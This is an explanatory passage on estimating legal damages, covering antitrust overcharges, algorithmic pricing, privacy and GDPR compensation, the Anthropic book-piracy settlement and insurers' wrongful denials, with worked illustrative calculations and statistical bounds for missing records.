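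Apple challenged the commission rates, the rejection of Google as a comparison and the 50% figure. The tribunal refused permission to appeal in November 2025 and replied that the law gives it wide discretion over amounts (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025)). Apple then went to the Court of Appeal, which will consider permission and the appeal in a single hearing (Zekaria (2026), *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*). The court scheduled the hearing for between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027 (Zekaria (2026), *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss*).

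A patent case shows a limit on a British judge's freedom to estimate. On 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court overturned an order that Apple pay the patent owner Optis $502 million, and rejected the trial judge's original figure of $56.43 million. The trial judge had invented his own valuation method, which the parties first saw in his draft judgment. Two of the justices wrote, "He had set up the valuation task to fail," according to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). The commission rates in *Kent* are less open to this objection, because the experts had argued about Steam, Epic and Paddle at trial.

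Overcharges also leave out people who bought nothing because the price was too high. Suppose a customer would have paid up to £9 for a service that should have cost £7 but cost £10. They lose £2 of value, and no payment record shows it. In a separate claim over Apple's iCloud storage, the consumer group Which? is seeking money for such customers. Monckton Chambers' *CAT refuses Apple's strike out of claim for "foregone consumer surplus"* (2026) reports that the tribunal refused to strike out that part of the claim. Estimating this loss requires evidence of what people would have been willing to pay.

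### Measuring only the unlawful part

American courts require a tighter link between the estimate and the wrong. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), more than two million cable television subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of raising prices by buying and swapping local cable systems, and gave four explanations of how it had done so. The trial judge allowed a class action on only one, that Comcast had deterred "overbuilders", companies that lay a second cable network where one already exists.

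The subscribers' expert used a regression to compare actual prices with prices in areas without the alleged misconduct, and he estimated damages of about $875 million. His model combined all four explanations and couldn't separate the effect of deterring overbuilders. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the class action could not go ahead, because a damages model must measure only the harm from the theory of liability that the court has accepted.

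The tribunal in *Kent* used one competitive commission for both of its findings against Apple, because it expected that ending either abuse would lead to roughly the same price. An American claimant would have to use a model to show that the prices would be similar. Experts can estimate the loss from each form of misconduct separately from the start, so that they still have a figure if the judge rejects one of the claims.

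### Rent-setting software

The *Comcast* rule is a serious problem for claims about pricing algorithms, because much of what the software does is legal. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, used competing landlords' confidential data. But a landlord may lawfully use software that reacts faster to local demand. In the invented example, a comparison between landlords with and without the software would include all 5 points. If 2 of those points came from better forecasting with the landlords' own data, only 3 count as damages, and the loss falls from $8.9 million to $5.4 million.

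In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used American data from 2005 to 2019 to try to separate coordination between landlords from responsiveness to market conditions. They found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings in the same market. A before-and-after comparison during a boom would therefore count some of this responsiveness as coordination. They then compared a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. The second model fitted better, and it implied that coordination added about $25 a month to rents in about 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

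In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, building on this work, put the cost at $70 a month for each affected renter and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. That implies about 4.5 million homes, so the two estimates broadly agree on how many homes were affected but differ almost threefold on the overcharge. The disagreement comes from economic modelling, so better counts of renters wouldn't settle it. Calder-Wang and Kim also had to work out by hand which property companies used the software, although the vendors already had that list.

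Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations without records of which ones used pricing algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as much more frequent adjustments. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose when both seemed to have adopted an algorithm, but not when only one had. Margins also didn't rise at stations that seemed to have adopted one but had no nearby competitor. This suggests the algorithms weakened competition, because if they had only predicted demand better, margins at isolated stations should have risen too.

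The RealPage settlements left these estimates untested in court. By late 2025, 26 property companies had agreed to pay about $142 million to settle renters' claims, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest American apartment manager. The total is under 4% of the White House estimate for a single year, though other defendants remained in the case and settlements reflect the risk of losing. RealPage's proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025 restricted its use of competitors' private data but included no payment, so the government did not have to prove an overcharge.

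### Amazon's pricing algorithm

The FTC's antitrust suit against Amazon alleges that the company used an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products where other shops would follow a price rise, raised its own price, and kept it high after they followed. The FTC alleges that this brought in more than $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon says that the FTC has mischaracterised a tool meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it stopped using the tool years ago.

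The $1 billion leaves out losses to customers of the other shops, who paid more if those shops raised their prices too. Suppose Amazon raised a price by $1 and sold a million units, and the shops that followed sold another two million at the higher price. Shoppers would lose $3 million, but Amazon would gain at most $1 million. An expert would need sales data from the other shops to estimate their customers' losses.

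The complaint also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off and on several times, including around big shopping events. Prices and demand are unusual during those events, so a before-and-after test that compared Nessie's prices with holiday sale prices would count ordinary discounts as evidence of an overcharge. An expert could instead compare the same products in ordinary weeks with Nessie on and off, or use products that Nessie never priced as the comparison group, provided that competitors hadn't changed their prices for those products too.

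### When a platform's own experiments are better

Platforms often try out a change on some users and not others. A holdout group is a small set of users, chosen at random, who don't get the change. Random choice means that the holdout group resembles everyone else except by chance, so an expert doesn't need to find a comparison market or guess which variables to control for:

**effect per person = average loss with the change − average loss in the holdout group**

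Suppose a platform with 20 million users introduces a new way of targeting advertisements but withholds it from a holdout group of 100,000. Over a year, 50 people in the holdout group lose money to scam advertisements, compared with 100 in every 100,000 other users. The new targeting therefore produced about 10,000 extra victims, or roughly 7,200 to 12,800 allowing for chance in the holdout group. The platform would still need banks' or victims' records to know who lost money.

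Holdouts work well when a change affects only the person who gets it, and they also suit decisions about individuals. An employer could send a random 1% of applicants to human reviewers who never see the software's score, then count the applicants the reviewers wanted to interview but the software would have rejected. A holdout among landlords would work badly, because a landlord without the software might raise rents in response to nearby buildings. The platform would have to hold out whole cities, which would make the result less precise because there are far fewer cities than buildings to compare.

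An experiment that ended years ago may also be of little use for estimating current harm, because users learn to recognise a scam and fraudsters learn to use the new targeting.

Only the platform can run these experiments, so an expert has to test whether it ran and reported them honestly:

- **Count the groups.** If the platform assigned 1% of 20 million users at random, about 200,000 should be in the holdout group, give or take 900. A file with only 197,000 suggests that someone or something removed people after the draw.
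- **Compare the groups beforehand.** Their losses and activity should match in the months before the change.
- **Ask for every experiment.** A company that ran ten tests might produce only the two that helped its case, so the expert should request the full register of tests along with the results.
- **Ask who commissioned the test.** A company could shield its experiments behind its lawyers, as Workday did with its bias tests.

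French courts may also ask the national competition authority for advice on the size of a loss, according to the French courts of appeal's *How are damages assessed and apportioned in cases of anti-competitive practices* (2024). That power covers only competition cases, so a French judge handling a deepfake fraud couldn't use it.

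## Putting a price on privacy and other harms without a market

An overcharge estimate starts from a price someone paid. A woman whose phone sent her health data to an advertising company paid nothing extra and may have lost no money. Courts still award compensation in such cases, and their methods can give totals that differ by a factor of a hundred or more for the same conduct.

### Five ways to get a figure

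| Method | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Violations × sum set by law | A count of violations and of the people affected |
| Company's gain | (Income with the data − income without it) − cost of earning the difference | Revenue, costs and ideally an experiment |
| Price difference | Buyers × (price paid − price they would have paid if they had known) | Sales records and a survey |
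| Willingness to pay or accept | People × average sum per month × months | Number of people, duration, and a survey or experiment |
| Added fraud risk | People × extra chance of fraud × average loss, plus the cost of precautions | The list of exposed people, and fraud records for them and for similar people |

Nearly all of them need the number of people affected.

The price difference works best when customers paid for a promise of privacy. Suppose a million people pay $5 a month for a health app that promises privacy but secretly shares their data. An expert runs a survey asking people to choose between versions of the app that differ in price and privacy, and finds that customers valued privacy at 50 cents a month. The loss is $6 million a year. The defendant can object that the survey measures only what buyers would have been willing to pay. If the company would not have dropped its price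 below $4.80, the difference is 20 cents a month and the loss is $2.4 million a year. The method gives no estimate when the service is free, as most social media and many chatbots are.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

Economists can also ask people how much they value their privacy, but the estimate depends on which question they ask. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to keep their data private, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. In 2019 Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to allow access to their data. For 98 million people, those amounts total $5.9 billion and $94 billion a year.

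The gap also appears when people make real choices. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) offered shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name. When offered a swap, about half of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those given the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

There is a good legal argument for using willingness to accept when someone already had the right to refuse, because the company took something that belonged to them. But a survey respondent can say $80 without having to turn down a real $20. In 2019 TechCrunch reported that Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that monitored their phones. That price was real, but anyone who wanted more than $20 stayed out, so it understates what the average person would accept.

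### *Rodriguez v. Google*

Google has a setting that controls whether it saves users' activity in other companies' apps. Anibal Rodriguez and others switched it off, but Google kept collecting the data in anonymised form. In September 2025 a jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and awarded $425,651,947. PYMNTS reports about 98 million users with 174 million devices, which works out to $4.34 per user or $2.45 per device. Fortune (2025) reports 98 million smartphones, or about $4 per device.

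The claimants had asked for $31.15 billion, or $318 per user, and the jury awarded 1.4% of that. Switching off a free setting shows that a person cares about the data, but not how much.

The claimants then asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to order Google to disgorge a further $2.36 billion, their estimate of its profit from the data. He refused in January 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026) explains how the claimants' expert, Lasinski, calculated this figure. He started with Google's US revenue from three advertising products and narrowed it to users who had switched the setting off. He then multiplied the result by the share of revenue that Google attributed to "conversions", cases in which someone who saw an advertisement then did what the advertiser wanted, such as downloading its app. This gave revenue of $4.14 billion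 before costs.

Google's expert, Langner, explained why the last step fails. If an advertiser spends $100 and $55 leads to downloads, Google attributes 55% to conversions. But the advertiser spent the $55 before Google measured anything. The data earns Google money only indirectly, by showing advertisers that their ads worked so they buy more. Seeborg wrote that the claimants needed to compare what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without reports based on this data. About 80% of advertisers also used an outside company to check their results, which suggests that many would have kept spending without those reports.

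Suppose, for illustration, that the 55% applied throughout, so that total spending was about $7.5 billion. Suppose also that advertisers without an outside tracker accounted for a fifth of that spending and would have cut theirs by a quarter. Google would then have lost 5% of $7.5 billion, or about $380 million, which is less than a tenth of Lasinski's figure. An expert in a similar case should ask for any experiment in which the platform withheld such reports from randomly chosen advertisers.

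The two sides also disputed whether some of the revenue was American or global. Under California law, claimants have to prove revenue and the company has to prove its costs, so the doubt about revenue counted against the claimants. Seeborg also refused because he saw no legal basis for letting claimants who had sought damages from a jury, and won less than they wanted, turn to the company's profits afterwards. Claimants who want the profits should explain before trial why damages can't account for them.

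### Fixed sums and the people they count

California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from the 1960s, avoids these calculations by setting damages at $5,000 per violation. In August 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken the law by recording what users typed into Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy. Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict* (2025).

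The lawyers suing Meta over the Flo app asked for $5,000 per class member but named no total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Meta has said damages could run to billions of dollars. Acuris' *CIPA Jury Verdict Against Meta Series* forecast hundreds of millions, with a decision on the amount in 2026. At $5,000 each, $500 million would cover 100,000 people and $5 billion would cover a million. The law sets the amount per person, but someone still has to work out how many Californians used the app and what it sent to Meta. The other companies in the case settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to Labaton's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*.

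How violations are counted matters as much as the number of people. If a woman answered Flo's questions on 20 occasions and each occasion counted as a separate violation, she would be owed $100,000. Illinois faced this problem under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle broke the law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The legislature changed the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery.

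Facebook settled the best-known Illinois case, over face recognition in users' photographs, for $650 million after Judge Donato rejected a $550 million deal. The class had about 6.9 million members, so statutory damages would have come to $6.9 billion even at the lower rate of $1,000 each. The settlement works out to $94 per class member, but fewer than a quarter of them filed claims, and those who did received about $397 each. None of these amounts came from an estimate of how much a person is harmed by having their face scanned.

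Fixed sums exist partly because the harm is small or hard to prove, and few people would sue without them. The sums can be far out of proportion to the harm. A Flo user who entered one date and a user who recorded a miscarriage would each receive $5,000. Judges can sometimes reduce the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), which concerned 1.85 million automated phone calls at $500 each, a federal appeals court held that a $925 million award could be disproportionate enough to violate the Constitution, and sent the case back to the trial judge.

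### Why a penalty is not a loss estimate

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for breaking a 2012 order about how it described users' control over their data. The case followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million people. The $57 per person that these figures imply is not a meaningful estimate of individual losses, because the case also covered other conduct, such as Facebook's use of phone numbers that people had supplied for security, and the money went to the US Treasury.

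The FTC wanted a penalty large enough to change Facebook's behaviour, and described the amount as about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. A company with the same victims and a tenth of the revenue would probably have paid much less. Facebook's users sued over much of the same conduct and settled for $725 million, about a seventh of the penalty. MLex calls that settlement a high-water mark for private privacy cases in the US. Neither amount is a suitable estimate of losses, because the penalty was meant to change behaviour and the settlement reflects the risk of losing at trial.

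### Concrete injury in US federal courts

Claimants in US federal court must have suffered a concrete injury to recover damages, even when the law fixes the amount. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report wrongly listed him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had put similar alerts on the files of 8,184 other people. A jury awarded each person about $7,300, or $60 million in total, and an appeals court later reduced the award.

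In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover for the false alerts in their credit files. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to a business during the seven months the case covered. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in the company's files, and the Court compared it to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The claimants argued that TransUnion must have sent many of those reports at other times, but the Court required proof. As a result, 77% of the class got nothing for lack of evidence that anyone had received their data.

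The Court also held that a risk of future harm isn't enough for damages unless the risk itself causes a separate harm. But it accepted that an intangible harm can be concrete if it resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, such as intrusion on someone's private life. That covers claims like the one against Google. The rule binds only federal courts, so some claims that fail there can proceed in state courts.

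The rule on risk limits the fifth method. Suppose hackers steal a million people's details from a company. Over the next two years, 3.0% of them suffer identity fraud, compared with 2.6% of similar people whose details were not stolen. The breach caused about 4,000 extra frauds, and at $500 each the loss is $2 million. If 100,000 people also spent two hours each changing passwords and checking accounts, and their time is valued at $20 an hour, that adds $4 million. The total is $6 million, or $6 per person exposed.

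This is a reasonable estimate for the group, but it may not help any individual in it. Of the 30,000 people who suffered fraud, 26,000 would have suffered it anyway, so each of the 30,000 can show only a 13% chance that the breach was responsible. A civil claimant normally has to show more than 50%.

### Article 82 and the €100 figure

European law uses a broader idea of harm. Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage". In the leading case, Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, had used an algorithm to predict which political party people were likely to favour. A man who learned that the algorithm had linked him to a party sought €1,000 for his upset. The service had not passed the prediction to anyone else, so it resembled the undisclosed alerts in *TransUnion*.

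The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself create a right to compensation. The claimant must show damage and a causal link, but the damage doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness. The court left the amount to national rules (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023). Unlike California's $5,000, the award may only compensate, and a national judge can't increase it for deliberate conduct by the company.

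In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data is damage in itself, and said it would not object to compensation of about €100. The case arose after scrapers used Facebook's search by phone number to collect data on more than 500 million people, which appeared online in 2021. The €100 was only guidance, because the court sent the case back to a lower court. According to the law firm DLA Piper, judges should consider how sensitive the data is, how people normally use it and whether the person can regain control. The court suggested the effort of changing a phone number as a possible yardstick.

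This is the most useful idea in the ruling for an estimator, because changing a phone number has an observable cost. It doesn't work for things people can't change, such as a medical history. The total also grows quickly with the number of people. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, calculated that €100 for each of the six million Germans affected would come to €600 million.

Other European sums don't line up with it:

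| Decision | What happened | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | Strangers published a phone number and profile data | About €100, as guidance |
| EU General Court, *Bindl*, 2025 | The European Commission's website sent an IP address to Meta | €400 |
| Leipzig Regional Court, 2025 | Meta's Business Tools broke data protection rules | €5,000 |

In *Bindl*, a German visitor signed in to an event page through Facebook, and signing in passed on his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. He was awarded €400 because that is what he asked for. This is four times the German figure, although most people would consider an IP address less sensitive than a mobile number. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) gives no calculation. The award also rests on a separate regulation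 for EU institutions, so it is only an indirect guide to Article 82. The Leipzig award, reported by the German law firm RA Plutte, is fifty times the Federal Court's figure.

Lawyers still disagree about whether losing control of personal data is damage or merely a cause of it. Freshfields read a September 2025 ruling, *Quirin Privatbank*, as requiring proof of some further effect, such as fear or annoyance. Allnutt and Becker conclude in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (2026) that the loss itself can count. They rely on *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (March 2026), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that damage includes the "mere" loss of control. The ruling also denies compensation to people whose own conduct was the determining cause of the damage. The claimant wanted at least €1,000 from an optician, which accused him of routinely signing up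 for newsletters to provoke violations and then demand compensation.

The disagreement determines whether an expert calculating a total multiplies by the number of people in the leaked file or only by the number who can show they were worried. A German court ruled in November 2025 that a new leak still counts as damage if hackers had already stolen the same data elsewhere, but that the earlier leak can reduce the amount.

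### What $3,000 a book measures

Copyright law uses fixed sums too. US courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had acted legally in training its Claude models on books but had broken the law by downloading millions of books from pirate websites, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

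The settlement covers 482,460 works. At the legal minimum they would have been worth $362 million, and at the maximum $72 billion. The agreed sum of about $3,000 a work is four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. It is a price for avoiding a trial, and it can't be read as an estimate of what an author lost. Two rough measures of that loss lie far apart on either side of it:

- **A lost sale.** Buying one copy of each book at $30 would have cost Anthropic about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement.
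- **A lost licence.** In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered a technology company three-year training rights at $5,000 a title, shared equally with the author. That would come to $2.4 billion for the whole list.

The licence is the better measure of what authors feel they lost, but it is a price for training, which Alsup had ruled lawful without a licence. The settlement covers Anthropic's conduct up to August 25, 2025, and does not release claims over the models' outputs or future training, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. An author whose sales fell because readers turned to AI-written books has received nothing for that loss.

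The list also leaves out most of the books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated files. Many were duplicates, but the class also excluded any book that lacked a standard identifier or a timely copyright registration. An author who had not registered a book got nothing for it, even if Anthropic took it from the same website.

The final payment for each work depends on how many works are claimed. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the whole fund, less fees and expenses, goes to claimants, who claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. The payment is therefore about $3,400 a work before fees. If only a tenth had been claimed, which is closer to the usual rate in class actions, it would have been about $31,000 for the same loss.

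Fixed sums made the missing logs less important. The lawyers needed a list of the books Anthropic had downloaded, but didn't have to count how often Claude reproduced them, the question that took so much effort with OpenAI's logs.

### Chatbot conversations

A leaked chatbot conversation is harder to price than a leaked phone number, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their work. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a "share" button, which created a web page that search engines could find.

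Suppose 200,000 people wrote those conversations (an invented number). The methods then give very different totals:

- **Company's gain.** Close to zero, since publishing the conversations earned xAI little or nothing.
- **Added fraud risk.** $1.2 million at the $6 a person calculated above.
- **Loss of control.** €20 million at the German €100.
- **Fixed sum.** $1 billion at California's $5,000, though it is doubtful that a wiretapping law covers pages that users created themselves.

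A flat amount per person fits badly here because most of the harm probably falls on a few people. A better estimate would value the conversations according to how sensitive they are. An expert could read a random sample with the names removed and find, say, that 2% reveal an identifiable person's health or sex life. If a court valued those 7,400 conversations at €1,000 each and the other 362,600 at €20, the total would be about €14.7 million, about half of it for the 2%. Reading the sample would itself intrude on people's privacy.

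The expert should also look for people who lost privacy without using the chatbot. If a man asks for advice about his sister's drinking, she loses control of that information too, but a count of accounts leaves her out. xAI could argue under *Brillen Rottler* that users caused their own loss by pressing the button. That argument is weaker if the button gave no warning about search engines, and it does not apply to the sister.

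A company that trains a model on conversations after users have opted out is in much the same position as Google in *Rodriguez*. A jury could value the intrusion at a few dollars a person, as the jury did there. Estimating the company's gain would require comparing the model with one trained without those conversations, and only the provider has the data and computing power to build that second model. Removing one person's chats has no measurable effect on the model, so an expert who values each user separately and adds up the results will get zero. The comparison has to leave out the whole group's conversations at once, and the provider may be able to test this on a smaller model at a fraction of the cost.

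## Estimating when records are missing, deleted or withheld

Estimating total losses requires the number of people affected as well as the loss per person. Sometimes nobody kept that number, or the company that has it won't hand it over. An estimator can still work out the lowest and highest totals that fit the available data. A court can go further and resolve the uncertainty against one side, usually the side that lost the records.

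### Bounds on wrongful denials in *Lokken*

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Gene Lokken's estate and the other patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, its software for predicting care needs, allege that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Since the 90% covers only the appealed denials, the wrongful share of all denials has two parts:

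**wrongful share = (share appealed × wrongful share of those) + (share not appealed × wrongful share of those)**

The first part is 0.2% × 90% = 0.18%. The second is 99.8% multiplied by an unknown. If none of the unappealed denials were wrong, the total is 0.18%, and if all of them were, it is 99.98%. These bounds are the lowest and highest values the data allow without guessing what is missing. The economist Charles Manski published this approach in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the gap between the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, here 99.8 percentage points.

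Both of the plaintiffs' figures are also weak. They plead the 90% "upon information and belief", which means they don't yet have direct proof. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans that Americans buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, whereas Lokken had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health cover for older people.

The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, has better figures for 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals to pay for admission to a skilled nursing facility, and the insurers overturned 95% of those (HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026)). The bounds are then 17.1% and 99.1%. Adding assumptions narrows them:

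| Assumption about the denials nobody appealed | Complaint's figures | HHS OIG's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% to 99.98% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| No more likely to be wrong than appealed ones | 0.18% to 90% | 17.1% to 95% |
| Also at least a tenth as likely to be wrong | 9.2% to 90% | 24.9% to 95% |
| Exactly as likely to be wrong | 90% | 95% |

The second row is plausible if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal and the most in need of care. The last row gives a single number, but only by assuming the answer for every denial that has no data. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's principle: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

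Appeals are even less useful for estimating what patients lost. Most people who won an appeal got their care, but late. Most of those who paid for care themselves or went without it never appealed, and the lower bound for people who did not appeal is zero.

An upper bound on total losses also requires a limit on how much each person could have lost, because a loss has no natural maximum, unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose 1,000 people fell for a scam, and bank records show that 700 of them lost £4,000 each on average. The lower bound is the known loss of £2.8 million. If the bank can show that none of the other 300 could have sent more than £25,000, the upper bound is £10.3 million.

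### Using appeals to disprove a company's claim

Appeals can be good evidence against a company that claims to make few mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this argument about platforms that remove users' posts. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and claims that 99% of the removals were correct, which allows for 10,000 mistakes. If it has reversed 15,000 removals on appeal, the claim is false, however few users appealed. A low appeal rate makes appeals less likely to expose a false claim, but it can't make a true claim look false.

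For nursing care, HHS OIG's lower bound of 17.1% would contradict an insurer's claim that 90% of its denials were right. This assumes that a reversal means the first decision was wrong. KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that a reversal can also mean the first request lacked the right documents. If that explained a third of the reversals, the lower bound would fall to 11.4% and still contradict the claim. If it explained half, the bound would fall to 8.6% and no longer contradict it.

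UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed to it, according to Healthcare Dive. The company may have been wrong in nearly all of these cases, or it may approve almost anyone who appeals because so few people do. If it approves almost anyone, a reversal is poor evidence that the original denial was wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* suggests checking this by having reviewers judge a sample of the successful appeals again, using the original standard and without knowing the outcome.

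### Re-reviewing a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed, would mostly settle the question. HHS OIG has done this once, for services that needed an insurer's approval in advance. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the steps:

1. It drew 250 denials at random from the 12,452 that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, sampling separately from large, medium and small insurers.
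2. It asked the insurers for the complete file on each case and dropped three that didn't qualify.
3. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked the cases that turned on paperwork or eligibility.
4. Where the dispute was about medical need, a doctor in the relevant specialty read the records. The service counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

Of the denials, 13.3% had met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. Assuming that unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones would therefore have given an error rate about six times too high. The two sources don't cover exactly the same insurers or define an error in the same way, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

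About four-fifths of the wrongful denials were still in place three months later. An estimate based on appeals would miss the people affected by these denials, who probably include most of those who lost money or care.

The 13.3% figure is not a good estimate for *Lokken*. It covers scans and injections as well as nursing care, and UnitedHealth says it didn't start using nH Predict until July 2019, a few weeks after the sampled denials. HHS OIG also couldn't estimate what the denials cost, because many files contained no prices. Even with a good re-review, estimating the average loss may therefore require other evidence, such as nursing homes' bills.

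A new sample could be small. If doctors reviewed 400 unappealed nursing-facility denials and found that 120, or 30%, were wrong, combining that result with HHS OIG's figures for appeals would give a wrongful share of about 42%. The 95% interval would be roughly 38% to 45%, a range of 7 points, compared with 82 from appeals alone. If 40 of the 400 files were missing and 108 of the rest showed wrongful denials, the share among unappealed denials would lie between 27% and 37% before allowing for sampling error, a 10-point range that matches the 10% of files missing.

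### What the court in *Lokken* has ordered

Such a review needs patients' files and Medicare's rules, but not the software. This matters because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) lets UnitedHealth withhold nH Predict's source code, rules and underlying data. The company must still produce documents about how the tool works, its development goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. It must also produce claims policies dating back to January 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the software arrived.

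That comparison gives another way to make an estimate. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the contractor behind the tool. If nothing else changed, more than half of the later denials would not have happened at the old rate. HHS OIG's 2026 data suggest a smaller effect. NaviHealth denied 14% of nursing-facility requests, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. If their patients were similar, about a fifth of naviHealth's denials were beyond the number those insurers would have issued. Neither comparison shows that a particular denial was wrong, and the before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of any other changes at the company.

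The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A medically correct denial could therefore still breach the contract, and a review of medical need would miss that.

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) describes the two measures of damages the plaintiffs have proposed. One is compensation for what patients lost through the breach. The other is a price premium, the amount by which all members overpaid for a plan that didn't deliver the promised review by people. The price premium can be estimated without the missing data, because it doesn't depend on how many denials were wrong. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change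 a price filed with a regulator. If the judge allows the defence and it succeeds, the plaintiffs will need the compensation measure, which requires some estimate of the denials nobody appealed. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

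### Employers who kept no time records

American courts worked out how to treat missing records in disputes over wages. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery wanted pay for the time they spent walking to their workbenches and preparing for work. Federal law required employers to record working hours, but the company's records didn't show this time. The Supreme Court set out a procedure:

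1. The workers have to prove that they did work for which the employer didn't pay them properly.
2. They need enough evidence to show the amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
3. The employer can then produce precise records or show that the inference is unreasonable.
4. If it can't, the court can award damages even though they are approximate.

The Court reasoned that an employer shouldn't benefit from failing to keep records that the law required. This resembles the rule in *Bigelow*, the cinema case from the same year, but it starts from a duty to keep records instead of a wrong that made measurement impossible. The first step still matters, because the pottery workers got nothing after a judge later found the disputed minutes too trivial to count.

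In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed a class of more than 3,000 workers to use a sample in place of missing time records. Tyson hadn't recorded how long workers at an Iowa pork plant took to put on and remove protective gear. An industrial relations expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. A second expert added those minutes to each worker's recorded hours and estimated that Tyson owed about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million.

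Tyson objected that the averages hid differences between workers. The Court answered that each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit, since Tyson's lack of records left no better evidence, and that a class could therefore use it too.

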